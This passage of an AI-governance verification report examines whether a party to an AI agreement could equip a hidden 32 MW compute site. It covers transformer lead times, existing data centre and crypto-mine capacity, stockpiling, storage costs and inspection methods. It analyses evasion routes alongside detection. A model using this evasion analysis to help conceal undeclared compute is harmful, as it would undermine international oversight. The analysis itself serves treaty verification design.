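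New factories should shorten the wait, though mostly not before 2027. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* forecasts nearly 200 GVA of new manufacturing capacity worldwide in 2026. In the United States, Siemens Energy plans to start making large power transformers in North Carolina in early 2027, and Eaton plans to open a plant for three-phase transformers in South Carolina the same year. Hitachi Energy's Virginia factory, due by 2028, is to be the country's largest for large power transformers. The company will also build a plant in Mississippi for units of 10 to 160 MVA, a range that includes the size a hidden site would need. *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that production there will not start until 2029. The energy research organization RMI considers the U.S. expansions announced so far too small to close the gaps it expects in 2030.

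Negotiators should therefore not assume that lead times will stay at their 2025 level. If serious talks began in 2029, after most of these factories had opened, a party that ordered transformers on the first day might get them much faster than it would today.

### How the wait depends on the buyer

An ordinary American firm has the weakest position because it waits behind utilities and cloud companies, and its purchase is too small to win special treatment. It could go to a broker such as Tarver, or buy a refurbished unit. Until recently it could also buy from China with little difficulty. Latitude Media's *Three questions left open by Trump's bulk power executive order* quotes Ben Boucher of Wood Mackenzie as saying that U.S. imports of large Chinese transformers have quadrupled since 2023, and that the increase follows demand from data centers.

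Buying foreign equipment may soon become harder. In August 2026, President Trump signed an executive order covering the bulk-power system, meaning power plants and lines of 69,000 volts or more. *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026) bars buying or importing foreign equipment for that system when the Secretary of Energy finds that it has links to certain foreign entities and poses an undue risk. The Department of Energy has until December 24, 2026 to issue detailed rules. Boucher thinks the order probably covers equipment down to the substation transformer but not the machines inside a data center. If so, a large site would lose a quick source of substation transformers, which take it the longest to buy, while a small site would lose little.

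A large cloud company has more options. Some developers now pay a premium for factory slots before choosing a site, according to pv magazine. A company with several slots can decide late which project gets which transformer. Its orders are also so large that a diverted unit would be hard to notice. Hubbell, an American equipment manufacturer, increased its sales to data centers by more than 80% in a year, according to *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* (Penrod, 2026). With purchases growing that fast, the equipment for one more 32 MW site would look like normal business.

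Reserved slots would help a hidden project only if the company could hide the diversion from its own staff, suppliers and government. The slots would help a government more, if the company cooperated.

A state with its own manufacturers is in the strongest position, because it can tell them whose orders to fill first. China is the most important case and the hardest to assess, because there seem to be no reliable public figures for its total transformer output, its total exports or how long Chinese buyers wait. The best evidence is indirect. Wood Mackenzie reports that American data centers bought Chinese units to shorten their lead times, especially units of 100 MVA and over, where the U.S. shortage is worst. The buyers expected to save time even though they had to ship very heavy machines across the Pacific and risk new trade restrictions. Since the start of 2025, by Wood Mackenzie's estimate,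 the U.S. has imported more than $22 billion of bulk-power equipment that the new order could affect, almost all of it Chinese. Factories that export on this scale could probably supply a secret domestic project without much difficulty.

The pre-pandemic wait of 7 to 14 months (30 to 61 weeks) roughly indicates how quickly a manufacturer could deliver an order it put ahead of all others, because buyers then faced a much shorter queue. Tarver's offer of 12 to 14 months is at the upper end of that range. Today's average wait is about 29 months, which is 15 to 22 months longer. Buyers spend that extra time waiting for a production slot, materials or parts. A government could remove most of it by taking the slot and parts from another customer. If bushings had to come from abroad on a two-year lead time, priority at the transformer factory would help much less.

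The United States could do something similar under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to fill national defense orders before others. But American factories meet only about 20% of the country's demand for transformers, according to Chopra and Boucher. *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025) puts the imported share of large high-voltage units at 80%. The government would therefore have fewer domestic factories to call on than China appears to have, and customers whose orders were displaced would want an explanation.

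### When an order would arrive

The delivery date relative to an agreement follows from a simple formula:

D = L − T − H

L is the lead time and T is the length of the talks, both in weeks. H is the head start, the number of weeks between the order and the start of talks. The equipment arrives D weeks after signature, or before signature if D is negative.

According to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on November 23, 2026 for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. If talks on a binding agreement also took a year, a power transformer ordered on the first day, with the average lead time of 128 weeks, would arrive 128 − 52 = 76 weeks after signature. Switchgear with a lead time of 44 weeks would arrive 8 weeks before signature. The table gives other cases, all for orders placed on the first day of talks. Its last column gives the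 latest order date for the equipment to arrive by signature, assuming the parties sign in November 2027.

| Equipment and case | Lead time (weeks) | One year of talks | Two years of talks | Order date for delivery by November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer, slowest | 210 | 158 weeks after | 106 weeks after | November 2023 |
| Power transformer, U.S. average | 128 | 76 weeks after | 24 weeks after | June 2025 |
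| Large power transformer, fastest in Wood Mackenzie's range | 80 | 28 weeks after | 24 weeks before | May 2026 |
| Power transformer with priority at the factory | 30–61 | 22 weeks before to 9 weeks after | 74 to 43 weeks before | September 2026 to April 2027 |
| Pad-mounted distribution transformer | 75 | 23 weeks after | 29 weeks before | June 2026 |
| Switchgear, U.S. average | 44 | 8 weeks before | 60 weeks before | January 2027 |

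The length of the talks matters about as much as the lead time. If the talks took two years, every item in the table except the two slowest would arrive before signature. A gap between signature and the start of monitoring would also give buyers more time. Suppose the agreement took effect at signature and monitoring of equipment began 120 days later, when chip registers would be due under the draft by Scher and colleagues. A buyer would then gain about 17 weeks. The average power transformer would still arrive 59 weeks after monitoring began, but the pad-mounted unit would be only 6 weeks late. Ratification could add months or years.

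A site cannot run until its last essential item arrives, so the slowest purchase determines when it can start. For a site with 20,000 H100s, the slowest purchase is probably the large power transformer or the high-voltage breakers. A site with 1,000 H100s would be waiting for a pad-mounted transformer. It needs only one or two of these, and its owner could take them from another project or buy them used. The shortage is therefore a weak obstacle for small sites, even though the average lead time for pad-mounted transformers is well over a year.

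The shortage can block a rush to buy only if several conditions hold. The buyer must need a large power transformer, must have waited until talks began to order it, and must have neither a reserved slot nor a government able to move it up the queue. The talks must be short. The rules must also cover deliveries, because otherwise a transformer that arrives 76 weeks late only delays the buyer.

For other buyers, the shortage mainly favors those who ordered first. A firm that joined the American queue in early 2025 could expect its transformers before November 2027, while later buyers would still be waiting. Developers have been ordering far ahead for ordinary commercial reasons. Chevron, for example, ordered seven gas turbines about two years before it signed a contract to supply Microsoft with electricity (Global Data Center Hub, *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*, 2026). An order that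 early is no sign of bad intent, but the equipment could still go to a hidden site later, and the sale would be years old by the time talks began.

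## How much equipment is already in place

A party that can't get new transformers before an agreement takes effect may not need any, because data centers, cryptocurrency mines and factories already have far more electrical equipment than a hidden site would use.

### Data centers

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body separate from the nuclear inspectors of the IAEA, publishes the most complete figures. Its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates the total power capacity of the computers installed in data centers and of the cooling and other equipment that supports them. The table gives this capacity in gigawatts (GW), with the increase from the previous year in brackets. The 2026 column is a rough interpolation between the 2025 figures and the agency's central projection for 2030. The lower numbers in that column are based on a constant growth rate,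 and the higher numbers on equal additions each year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (rough) | Average load in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 97 (+14) | 114 (+17) | 131–136 (+17 to +22) | 55 |
| United States | 42 (+7) | 52 (+10) | 59–62 (+7 to +10) | 26 |
| China | 24 (+4) | 28 (+4) | 33–36 (+5 to +8) | 13 |

The 2026 numbers may be too low for the United States, because the largest cloud companies announced a 75% increase in capital spending for that year. The supply of memory chips limits how many AI servers can be added. Analysts estimate that the world can make enough high-end memory for about 25 GW of them a year through 2027. Announced projects are a poor guide to how much will be built. By January 2026, large customers in Texas, mainly data centers, had requested more than 230 GW of grid connections, compared with the state's record peak demand of 85 GW.

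Average load is less than half of capacity because servers rarely work at their maximum. IEA calculates a server's average power as

average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilization + idle power

Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume that an AI server draws 20% of its rated power when idle. They also assume that training uses 80% of a server's computing capability, and that answering users will use 20% by 2030. On those assumptions, a 10 kW server would average (10 − 2) × 0.8 + 2 = 8.4 kW in training, but only 3.6 kW when answering users. A hidden training site would therefore use its transformers more fully than most data centers do.

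The capacity figures also give a rough idea of how many transformers data centers hold. At a power factor of 0.95, 114 GW needs 120 GVA of transformer capacity, or about 190 GVA with spares in the same proportion as in Schneider Electric's 3.8 MW plan. That is equivalent to 48,000 distribution transformers of 2.5 MVA without spares, or 76,000 with them. A site with 20,000 H100s would need 14 to 27 transformers of this size. The real total is probably higher, since many older sites use smaller ones.

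Even 190 GVA could be too low, because IEA counts only installed computers. If an owner builds a hall for 50 MW and fills less than half of it, the estimate leaves out the unused part, although transformers for the full 50 MW may be in place. Data centers also often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. There seems to be no public estimate of how much equipment this adds.

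### The share used for AI

About a quarter to a third of this capacity serves AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at once. It multiplied the number of each type of chip by that chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for the rest of the server, networking and cooling. The IEA expects AI-focused data centers to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That implies at most 155 TWh in 2025, or an average load of just under 18 GW. AI's electricity use rose by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centers.

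Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, of which 15.7 GW is for computing equipment. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates that the list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Dividing 20.4 GW by that share gives about 44 GW for AI worldwide, with a range of 26 to 68 GW. This assumes that unlisted sites need as much power per unit of computing as listed ones, but they may need more because the list concentrates on newer sites.

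National figures are less precise. AI uses "only a few percent" of American electricity, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), and each percent is an average of about 4.5 GW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count in which China has 1.12 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 6%. That share of 30 GW would be less than 2 GW, so most of China's 28 GW probably serves ordinary computing.

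That ordinary capacity still matters, because a transformer bought for web servers can power AI chips just as well. The harder part of converting an older hall is inside the building, where the owner might have to replace the cooling and the wiring to the racks, or spread the chips thinly across the floor, because the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025.

### Cryptocurrency mines

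A cryptocurrency mine has an electrical supply similar to an AI data center's, since both run thousands of high-power chips for long periods. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), by the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA), counts 137 mines, which the agency found through trade publications, company reports, news articles and companies' replies to members of Congress. EIA could estimate the maximum power of only 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW. That averages about 100 MW per mine, enough for three hidden sites of 32 MW each. EIA had both a location and a capacity for only 52 mines.

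Cryptocurrency mines are hard to count partly because they range from single workstations to sites with 100,000 machines. Operators also stack the machines in containers and move them wherever electricity is cheaper. Even when EIA found a mine, information about its power use was often missing or unclear. The agency obtained emergency clearance for a mandatory monthly survey in January 2024 but later discontinued the survey. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better tracking of mines as an option for the federal government.

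Worldwide estimates vary even more. In late January 2024, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated in its index that Bitcoin mining's power demand was 19 GW, with bounds of 9.1 and 44 GW.

Some mines take electricity directly from a power plant, so an investigator who looked only at a utility's sales to customers could miss them. EIA found five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania whose output rose sharply after miners arrived in 2021. Large power supplies can also pass from one industry to another. Two mines in Rockdale, Texas, occupy the site of a former aluminum smelter, and their operators estimate that each could need up to 500 MW.

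China's 2021 crackdown on cryptocurrency mining is a partial precedent for finding hidden computing. Many miners moved to the United States, but the EIA notes reports that some mining continued in China. If those reports are right, even a government on its own territory did not find or close every site. A government hiding a site from foreign inspectors would have an easier task than miners hiding from their own government.

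An AI developer could reuse a cryptocurrency mine's transformers and switchgear, but would probably need better cooling and much faster connections between the chips. Those purchases might attract attention even though the electrical supply would not.

### Factories and under-used data centers

American industry drew an average of 120 GW in 2025, according to Ostrovsky, more than twice the average load of all the world's data centers. Much of that goes to factories too small to hide a large computing site. But Parshall counts roughly fifty industrial sites at 150 MW or more, which together would draw at least 7.5 GW. At the smallest, 32 MW would be about a fifth of the load. A steel plant that closed one furnace could free that much power without buying a transformer, and its total electricity use could stay about the same once the new computers were running.

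Under-used data centers in China would be more convenient, because they already have the building, cooling and network connections. The IEA reports that senior officials, including the president, have warned against overinvestment, that developers have cancelled many projects, and that in 2025 China registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips each. None of this shows how much completed capacity is idle, and there seems to be no reliable public figure. The agency's tables give Chinese data centers a capacity factor of 48%, the same as the world average, but this doesn't measure how busy they are, because the agency's model takes server utilization rates from American estimates. If 5% of China's 28 GW were idle, that capacity could supply about 44 sites of 32 MW each.

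### Transformers in general

Data centers own only a small part of the world's transformers. No complete public count of the rest seems to exist, even for the United States. Parshall gives a figure of about 60,000 distribution substations, which probably have at least one transformer each. If each substation handled only 10 MW, the bottom of Parshall's range, they could carry 600 GW in total. Distribution transformers number in the tens of millions, but most are small, serve a few houses, and would be of little use to a data center.

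Transformers are hard to count because they have many different owners. Utilities keep records of their own transformers but may not have records of those their customers own. A national register would have to combine records from thousands of utilities with those of factories, mines, hospitals and other private owners, who may not keep them in a comparable form.

Much of this equipment also has room for more load, because utilities build for the few hours of highest demand. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid could provide 76 GW of spare capacity if data centers partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%. This figure is for the whole grid, so a particular substation might have no room. But a hidden site could pause its training runs at peak times and use capacity that is free only for the rest of the day.

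### What a small error can hide

A simple formula shows how many hidden sites an error in a national or world total could cover:

number of sites = fractional error × total load ÷ load of one site

Data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of about 55,400 MW over the year's 8,760 hours. A 1% error in that average is 554 MW, which would be enough to power about 17 sites with 20,000 H100s each, at 32 MW per site, or about 350 sites with 1,000 H100s each.

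| Total for 2025 | Size | One 32 MW site as a share | Sites within a 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World data centers, average load | 55 GW | 0.06% | 17 |
| World data centers, installed capacity | 114 GW | 0.03% | 36 |
| U.S. data centers, average load | 26 GW | 0.13% | 8 |
| Chinese data centers, average load | 13 GW | 0.24% | 4 |
| U.S. industry, average load | 120 GW | 0.03% | 38 |

Actual errors are probably larger than 1%. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, while the IEA estimates 183 TWh. The difference is an average load of about 1 GW, as much as 32 hidden sites would draw. The estimates differ this much even though they are not fully independent, since the IEA uses a modeling approach that Smith's laboratory, Lawrence Berkeley, developed.

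Both models start from the number of servers that manufacturers ship and assume how hard those servers work. Smith and colleagues lowered their estimates for past years partly because the reported shipments of AI chips in 2023 and 2024 had fallen. In one of their scenarios, raising both the idle power and the utilization of AI servers that handle users' requests from 20% to 30% increases projected American consumption in 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh, or about 15 GW in average load. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, considers the main national estimates credible but calls them proxies because they depend on shipments, project announcements and assumed load factors.

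The world's data centers gained 17 GW of capacity in 2025, or about 47 MW a day, so even a day-old total would be wrong by more than the hidden site's whole load.

Better statistics would help only a little. If an analyst subtracted the declared data centers from an estimate of the total, the remainder would contain the errors in both figures. The owner of an undeclared site might also have recorded its electricity use as a factory's, which would leave it out of the data center total. Even if the analyst did find an unexplained 32 MW, they would not know where it was being used.

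### Why individual records work better

The same 32 MW is much easier to notice locally. It is only 0.13% of the average load of American data centers, but it would be nearly a third of the load on a 100 MW substation, so a utility engineer would know if a customer that size had appeared.

Another advantage of records of individual items is that inspectors can use them without knowing how much equipment a country has in total. If inspectors find a 2.5 MVA transformer supplying a hall of servers and its serial number is not in the baseline declaration, they have found an undeclared item. The method still depends on inspectors reaching the right building.

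But site records have to come from close inspection. Epoch AI estimates a site's power partly by counting the cooling units and fans visible in satellite images. It expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave total power capacities from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The 51 MW range for one building is larger than the entire hidden site. So satellite images can show that a large data center exists, but its owner could still understate its capacity by tens of megawatts. Inspectors could narrow the uncertainty by reading the electricity meters and the plates on the transformers.

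Public lists also miss smaller data centers. Epoch AI mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later, and acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI computing.

### Why existing equipment is harder to divert than it looks

Most of the equipment in these totals is already in use. The average load is 48% of capacity, but the same transformers have to carry the peak, so half of them can't simply be taken away. AI data centers use more of their capacity, averaging 60–80%, according to Epoch AI. The spares in the earlier estimate total 70 GVA, enough to supply about 2,000 hidden sites, but they are spread across thousands of buildings, where they protect working computers from outages. An owner who removed them would put at risk a facility that typically costs $30 billion per gigawatt.

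The largest sites are also well known. The top five on Epoch AI's list account for 28% of the list's computing power, and such sites appear in construction permits, grid connection agreements and satellite images. Cryptocurrency mines are the main exception. The EIA has fully documented only 52 of 137.

Moving a large transformer would leave evidence too. Workers have to disconnect it, lift it with heavy equipment and take it away on a special vehicle. The utility and the haulage company would have records, and the empty space it left might be visible from above. Epoch AI notes that American substations are usually outdoors, while those in China are often indoors, so satellite images would be less useful there. Smaller distribution transformers are easier to move unnoticed. Little research seems to have been published on how long these traces last.

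The shortage of equipment may be the strongest protection. If a party takes a 40 MVA transformer from a declared site after monitoring begins and does not replace it, inspectors can see that the site has lost capacity. If the party orders a replacement, inspectors can detect the purchase through procurement monitoring, and delivery may take more than two years. A party that moved the transformer before the cut-off date would avoid being seen to lose capacity, but it would still have a gap to explain or fill.

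None of this helps much if the party brings the chips to a site that already has a transformer. A cryptocurrency mine, a steel plant or a half-empty data center could change its use without moving any heavy electrical equipment, and its electricity bill might hardly change. Inspectors would have to look for the chips, the new cooling equipment and the network connections. At a former cryptocurrency mine, the pattern of electricity use could also give them a clue, because miners often cut their consumption when power prices rise, while an AI developer with hundreds of millions of dollars in chips would have more reason to keep them running.

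## Keeping equipment in reserve until it is needed

A party planning a hidden site could also buy equipment years early and store it. Inspectors who found a yard full of transformers would have to judge whether the transformers were an ordinary reserve or a stockpile for an undeclared data center. Utilities and data center developers buy ahead too, often in far larger quantities than one hidden site would need.

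### What utilities keep

Utilities keep spare transformers because a single storm can destroy thousands. Duke Energy had to replace about 16,000 after hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, more than other utilities need in a year, according to Utility Dive. After a disaster, a big utility may be able to get 10,000 or more distribution transformers through mutual-aid networks with other utilities. Florida Power & Light, which has about 5.8 million customers, stocks enough every year for a Category 4 hurricane or worse, one of its managers said at the Florida Public Service Commission's *2023 Hurricane Season Preparation Briefing by Florida Electric Utilities* (2023). Although two hurricanes hit its area in 2022, it was still able to supply some equipment to its neighbors.

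It is unclear how much utilities added to these stocks during the shortage. Wood Mackenzie gives no quantities for the pole-top transformers that many of them stockpiled in 2022 and 2023. In a survey reported by the American Public Power Association (2022), 80% of public utilities had fewer pole-top or pad-mounted transformers than in 2018, and the median stock was down 25%. Some of the buying may therefore have only replaced depleted stock. By August 2023, utilities held, on average, enough distribution transformers for about two hurricanes, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Supporting Statement for Emergency Collection of Distribution Transformer Inventories* (2023). The department was seeking emergency clearance to survey utilities' inventories, so it probably had no reliable count of its own. In April 2024, the head of Hubbell said that distributors' stocks of utility products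 were back to about 90 days, but that some customers still held more than usual (GuruFocus, 2024).

Pole-top transformers would be of little use to a hidden data center. A common size is 25 kVA, so a site that needed 34 MVA would have to connect about 1,360 of them. Most also supply household voltages. An inspector can therefore worry less about a yard full of pole-top units than about a few pad-mounted or substation transformers.

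Spare large transformers are rarer because they cost so much. *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves*, a 2023 report by the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers units of 100 MVA or more, which can cost $10 million each. Most of the utilities GAO interviewed keep some kind of spare equipment. Cold spares are kept in storage, while hot spares run on the grid even though the utility doesn't need their capacity. Some utilities said they couldn't afford a spare large transformer.

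Utilities can also share spares through voluntary schemes, such as the Spare Transformer Equipment Program. The company Grid Assurance keeps a stockpile for subscribers and also sells to other buyers, according to Energy Central's *The US Transformer Shortage*. The shortage roughly doubled Grid Assurance's own wait for new equipment.

In 2015 Congress told the U.S. Department of Energy to plan a national reserve of large power transformers, and a team led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory did the technical work, according to the department's *Addressing Security and Reliability Concerns of Large Power Transformers*. In 2017 the department concluded that it should instead encourage utilities to keep and share their own spares. People in the industry later told GAO that government orders for a federal stockpile could lengthen the wait for other buyers. They also said the stockpile would need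 many different designs, because each large transformer tends to be unique, and might need several secure sites to be close enough to the utilities it served.

In 2024, a federal advisory council suggested a "virtual" reserve, in which the government would be the buyer of last resort so that manufacturers would keep spare factory capacity. This kind of reserve would be awkward to declare under an AI agreement, because inspectors would have no transformers to count even though the state could get new ones quickly.

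Some utility staff proposed to GAO that the government compile a national list of available spares, which suggests that there wasn't one in 2023. But at least one regional grid operator requires its utilities to describe their spares and sharing agreements. Inspectors could check a declaration against records like these.

### Developers who buy before they have a site

Data center developers often reserve factory output years ahead to avoid the queue. Compass Datacenters, which builds for large technology companies, has an agreement with Siemens for up to 1,500 units over five years, each combining medium-voltage switchgear and transformers. The number of distribution transformers needed for a site with 20,000 H100s would be only 1–2% of that total. Compass also has a $3 billion agreement with Schneider Electric for prefabricated data center modules, according to The Fast Mode.

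Other developers have made similar deals. Schneider Electric (2025) announced a $1.9 billion agreement to supply Switch, a data center company, with power modules and chillers. Schneider's $373 million agreement with Digital Realty guarantees factory capacity and adds a production line for low-voltage switchgear, as TechInformed reports.

Wood Mackenzie describes buyers who commit to transformers years in advance, specifying only basic characteristics such as voltage and capacity. They confirm the details 16 weeks before production starts. An inspector reading the original contract might learn how much capacity the buyer had reserved but not where the transformers would go.

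Reservations have become a large part of the market for gas turbines, which some data centers now use instead of a grid connection. In May 2025, GE Vernova had 29 GW of turbine orders and another 21 GW of slot reservations, according to Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says* (2025). Only about a third of the reserved capacity was for data centers. In the first quarter of 2026, the company signed 19 GW of reservations and 2 GW of firm orders, according to Global Data Center Hub.

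In January 2025, when Chevron and its partners announced their plan to power data centers, they had not yet chosen sites for their seven turbines, Fortune (2025) reported. Joulent, one partner's power business, also bought high-voltage equipment early. Its finance chief said this helped win the later deal with Microsoft, according to Argus Media's *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026).

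Fermi America had a site in Texas but no tenant. According to Converge Digest, it obtained a $120 million loan for high-voltage equipment, expandable by $100 million, and a $500 million loan for turbines. The loans are called "warehouse facilities", a financial term that does not mean the equipment is in a warehouse. In May 2026 the company was still promising to sign a binding agreement with a tenant within 90 days (Bloomberg Government's *Fermi Plans to Hire New CEO and Secure Tenant Within 90 Days* (2026)).

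Companies can also buy physical storage as a service. Maddox, a transformer supplier, lets customers buy early and stores the equipment at its own locations until their sites are ready, according to Data Centre Magazine's *How Data Centres Should Approach Transformer Procurement*, which largely reflects the supplier's view. A data center company could therefore own dozens of transformers without having any on its property.

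The lack of a site or customer for the equipment proves little, so inspectors would learn more by asking for the records that a commercial buyer normally has, such as loan agreements, insurance policies and plans for using the equipment. A state-owned company could also produce convincing plans, but it would then have to explain why any equipment was still in storage after the planned date.

### Storing transformers

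The storage periods below are typical of industry practice, and a manufacturer may set stricter limits for a particular model.

The main danger to a transformer in storage is water. Paper insulates the coils, and damp paper insulates less well and ages faster once the transformer is running. Manufacturers usually ship large units without oil to save weight, and fill the tank with dry air or nitrogen at slightly above atmospheric pressure. If the tank leaks, dry gas escapes and damp air stays out. Staff check the pressure regularly. They also measure the gas's dew point, the temperature at which its moisture condenses, to estimate how much water is in the paper.

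Gas is normally a short-term measure. After about three to six months, the owner usually has to draw a vacuum in the tank and fill it with oil. Staff then test oil samples, perhaps once a year, for water content and the voltage the oil can withstand. They also measure the insulation's electrical resistance and run small heaters in the control cabinet. With this care, a transformer can last in storage for many years. If it gets damp, a specialist can often dry it with heat and vacuum.

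Filling a transformer with oil creates evidence, because a 40 MVA unit might need about 20,000 liters and the crew has to bring pumps, filters and vacuum equipment. The owner could instead connect the transformer to the grid as a hot spare, and an inspector would then see only ordinary spare capacity. The transformer would still need oil, but running it would keep it warm and dry. Without any load, it might lose 25 kW as heat, which costs about $22,000 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

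Distribution transformers need less attention. Liquid-filled models arrive sealed and can stand outdoors on firm ground, with occasional checks for leaks and rust. Dry-type models, which have no oil, need dry indoor storage.

### Storing switchgear, chillers and batteries

When warm, damp air meets cold switchgear, water can condense on the insulators and let current leak across their surface once the equipment is switched on. The water also corrodes the contacts. Owners therefore store switchgear indoors and run its built-in heaters from a temporary power supply. Before using a breaker that has been stored for years, a technician should operate it several times, replace any dried lubricant and test the insulation. The metal parts can last for decades, but the electronic relays that detect faults may need new components or software.

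A chiller contains a sealed circuit of refrigerant. Manufacturers ship some models with the refrigerant inside and others with a holding charge, which is nitrogen at low pressure that keeps out air and moisture. Staff check the pressure during storage because a leak can let in moisture, which can react with the refrigerant and oil to form acids that damage the compressor. They also drain the water from the tubes so that it can't freeze or corrode them. Rubber seals can dry out, and staff need to turn the shafts of some compressors and pumps from time to time. A chiller that has been idle for five years may need new seals and oil. Its refrigerant could also be harder to buy by then, because many governments are phasing down several common types.

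Batteries are the worst items to store. A lead-acid battery slowly loses charge, and if it stays discharged, hard crystals form on its plates and permanently reduce its capacity. Many manufacturers call for a recharge about every six months at 25°C. Self-discharge roughly doubles with each 10°C rise, so a rough rule for the interval is

months between charges = 6 × 2^((25 − T) ÷ 10)

where T is the storage temperature in degrees Celsius. At 35°C the interval is only three months. Recharging doesn't stop aging, and lead-acid batteries of the kind data centers use often need replacing after about five years in service. Lithium-ion batteries lose charge more slowly and usually last longer. They keep best in a cool place at partial charge, but a large store of them is a fire risk and may need special permits.

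### Warranties, space and transport

A manufacturer's warranty commonly lasts 12 months from start-up or 18 months from shipment, whichever ends first, so equipment stored for three years would have no cover left unless the buyer had paid for an extension. The warranty may also require storage records and a start-up visit by the manufacturer's technician. A party hiding a site would probably give up the warranty to avoid such a visit. It would then need its own experts to test the equipment and would have to pay for any failure itself.

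The equipment for a 32 MW site might take up about 2,000 square meters, including room to move it, which is an ordinary size for a warehouse and yard. Weight is a greater constraint, because the ground under a large transformer and the roads and bridges leading to it must support a very heavy load.

Storing a transformer away from its final site means paying for a second move, which also creates another set of transport records. One utility told GAO that moving a large transformer about 275 miles by road had cost more than $400,000. Another had a trailer for such moves that cost over $1 million. The heaviest units travel on special rail cars, and the American electrical industry had only ten of these in April 2023. A 40 MVA transformer is smaller than those in GAO's report and should be cheaper to move.

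### The yearly cost for a 32 MW site

A rough estimate of the holding cost starts with the price of the equipment. The table covers a site with 20,000 H100s and some spare capacity, but no generators or central batteries. The large-transformer price comes from recent European orders, and the other prices are assumed round figures.

| Equipment | Quantity | Assumed price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
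| Large power transformers (40 MVA) | 2 | $1.4 million each | $2.8 million |
| Distribution transformers (2.5 MVA) | 20 | $150,000 each | $3.0 million |
| Medium-voltage switchgear line-ups | 4 | $500,000 each | $2.0 million |
| Main low-voltage switchboards | 20 | $200,000 each | $4.0 million |
| Chillers (420 tons) | 18 | $700 per ton | $5.3 million |
| All equipment | | | $17.1 million |

The yearly cost is then

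holding cost = purchase price × (cost of capital + insurance) + space + upkeep

The cost of capital is what the money could have earned elsewhere, or the interest on a loan. With 8% for capital, 1% for insurance, $100 per square meter for space, and $200,000 for inspections, tests, heating and guards, the result is

$17.1 million × 0.09 + $0.2 million + $0.2 million = about $1.9 million a year

That is 11% of the purchase price. If every item cost twice as much, the total would be about $3.5 million. For a government that ignored the cost of capital, it would be only about $0.6 million. Adding 14 battery units, priced at $450,000 each, would add about $1 million a year, including the battery life lost in storage.

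Five years of storage without batteries would cost less than $10 million, or under 2% of the price of the chips. Fermi's $120 million loan for high-voltage equipment alone is about seven times the price of everything in the table.

### Whether it would suit later chips

Stockpiled equipment has to suit the chips its owner can get when the site opens, perhaps three to five years after the purchase. Total power is unlikely to be a problem, because newer chips do more computing per megawatt, but the design of the data center could change much more.

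AI racks are becoming denser. A rack of GB200 chips draws about 130 kW, and Switch is planning campuses for racks of up to 2 MW, according to Converge Digest's *Multi-Gigawatt Campuses Drive $1.9B Power and Cooling Agreement*. Density mainly affects the equipment close to the rack. The same substation transformer can supply 32 MW to about 250 GB200 racks or to 16 of the 2 MW racks, but the cables, switchboards and cooling pipes have to change.

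Dense racks are also changing the voltage at which power is distributed. Many current AI racks use direct current internally at about 54 volts. A 1 MW rack would need about 18,500 amperes at that voltage, which takes a great deal of copper, but only 1,250 amperes at 800 volts. Nvidia announced in 2025 that it would support 800-volt direct-current distribution from 2027.

A hall that runs on 800-volt direct current could still use old distribution transformers. They can supply 480-volt alternating current to a rectifier, which converts it to 800-volt direct current. A newer design would convert medium-voltage power straight to 800 volts and would not need the stored transformers. Low-voltage switchboards would be less useful with either design. Alternating current falls to zero 100 or 120 times a second, which helps a breaker put out the arc that forms when its contacts open. Direct current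 does not fall to zero this way, so the hall would need breakers built for it. A party could avoid the problem by choosing chips in older server designs, if they were still available.

High-voltage transformers and breakers lie upstream of all these changes, but they have to match the local grid. A transformer built for a 110,000-volt line can't connect to a 220,000-volt one, because its adjustable taps typically change the voltage ratio by only about 10%. Distribution transformers also come in so many configurations that utilities find it hard to share them in emergencies, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Distribution Transformer Webinar Text Alternative* (2026). But utilities seem less particular after a severe storm, when they "take whatever transformers they can get", as Ben Boucher of Wood Mackenzie told Utility Dive. The owner of a stockpile could also choose a site to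 suit the transformers it already had.

Cooling equipment is a riskier purchase. GB200s already need far fewer chillers than H100s, and Nvidia says its next generation, Rubin, can be cooled with 45°C water, which outdoor coils and fans can supply in nearly any climate. Chillers stored for H100s would still work, since colder water also cools the newer chips, but most of them would be unnecessary. Chillers are not obsolete yet, though. Switch is buying them for campuses that will support 2 MW racks.

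Coolant distribution units for liquid-cooled sites are harder to buy early. Their capacity has grown so quickly that a unit chosen today might be far too small for a future rack, or have the wrong connections and flow rate.

| Equipment | Condition after five years of good storage | Fit with newer AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage transformers and breakers | Little change | Good, if they match the grid voltage |
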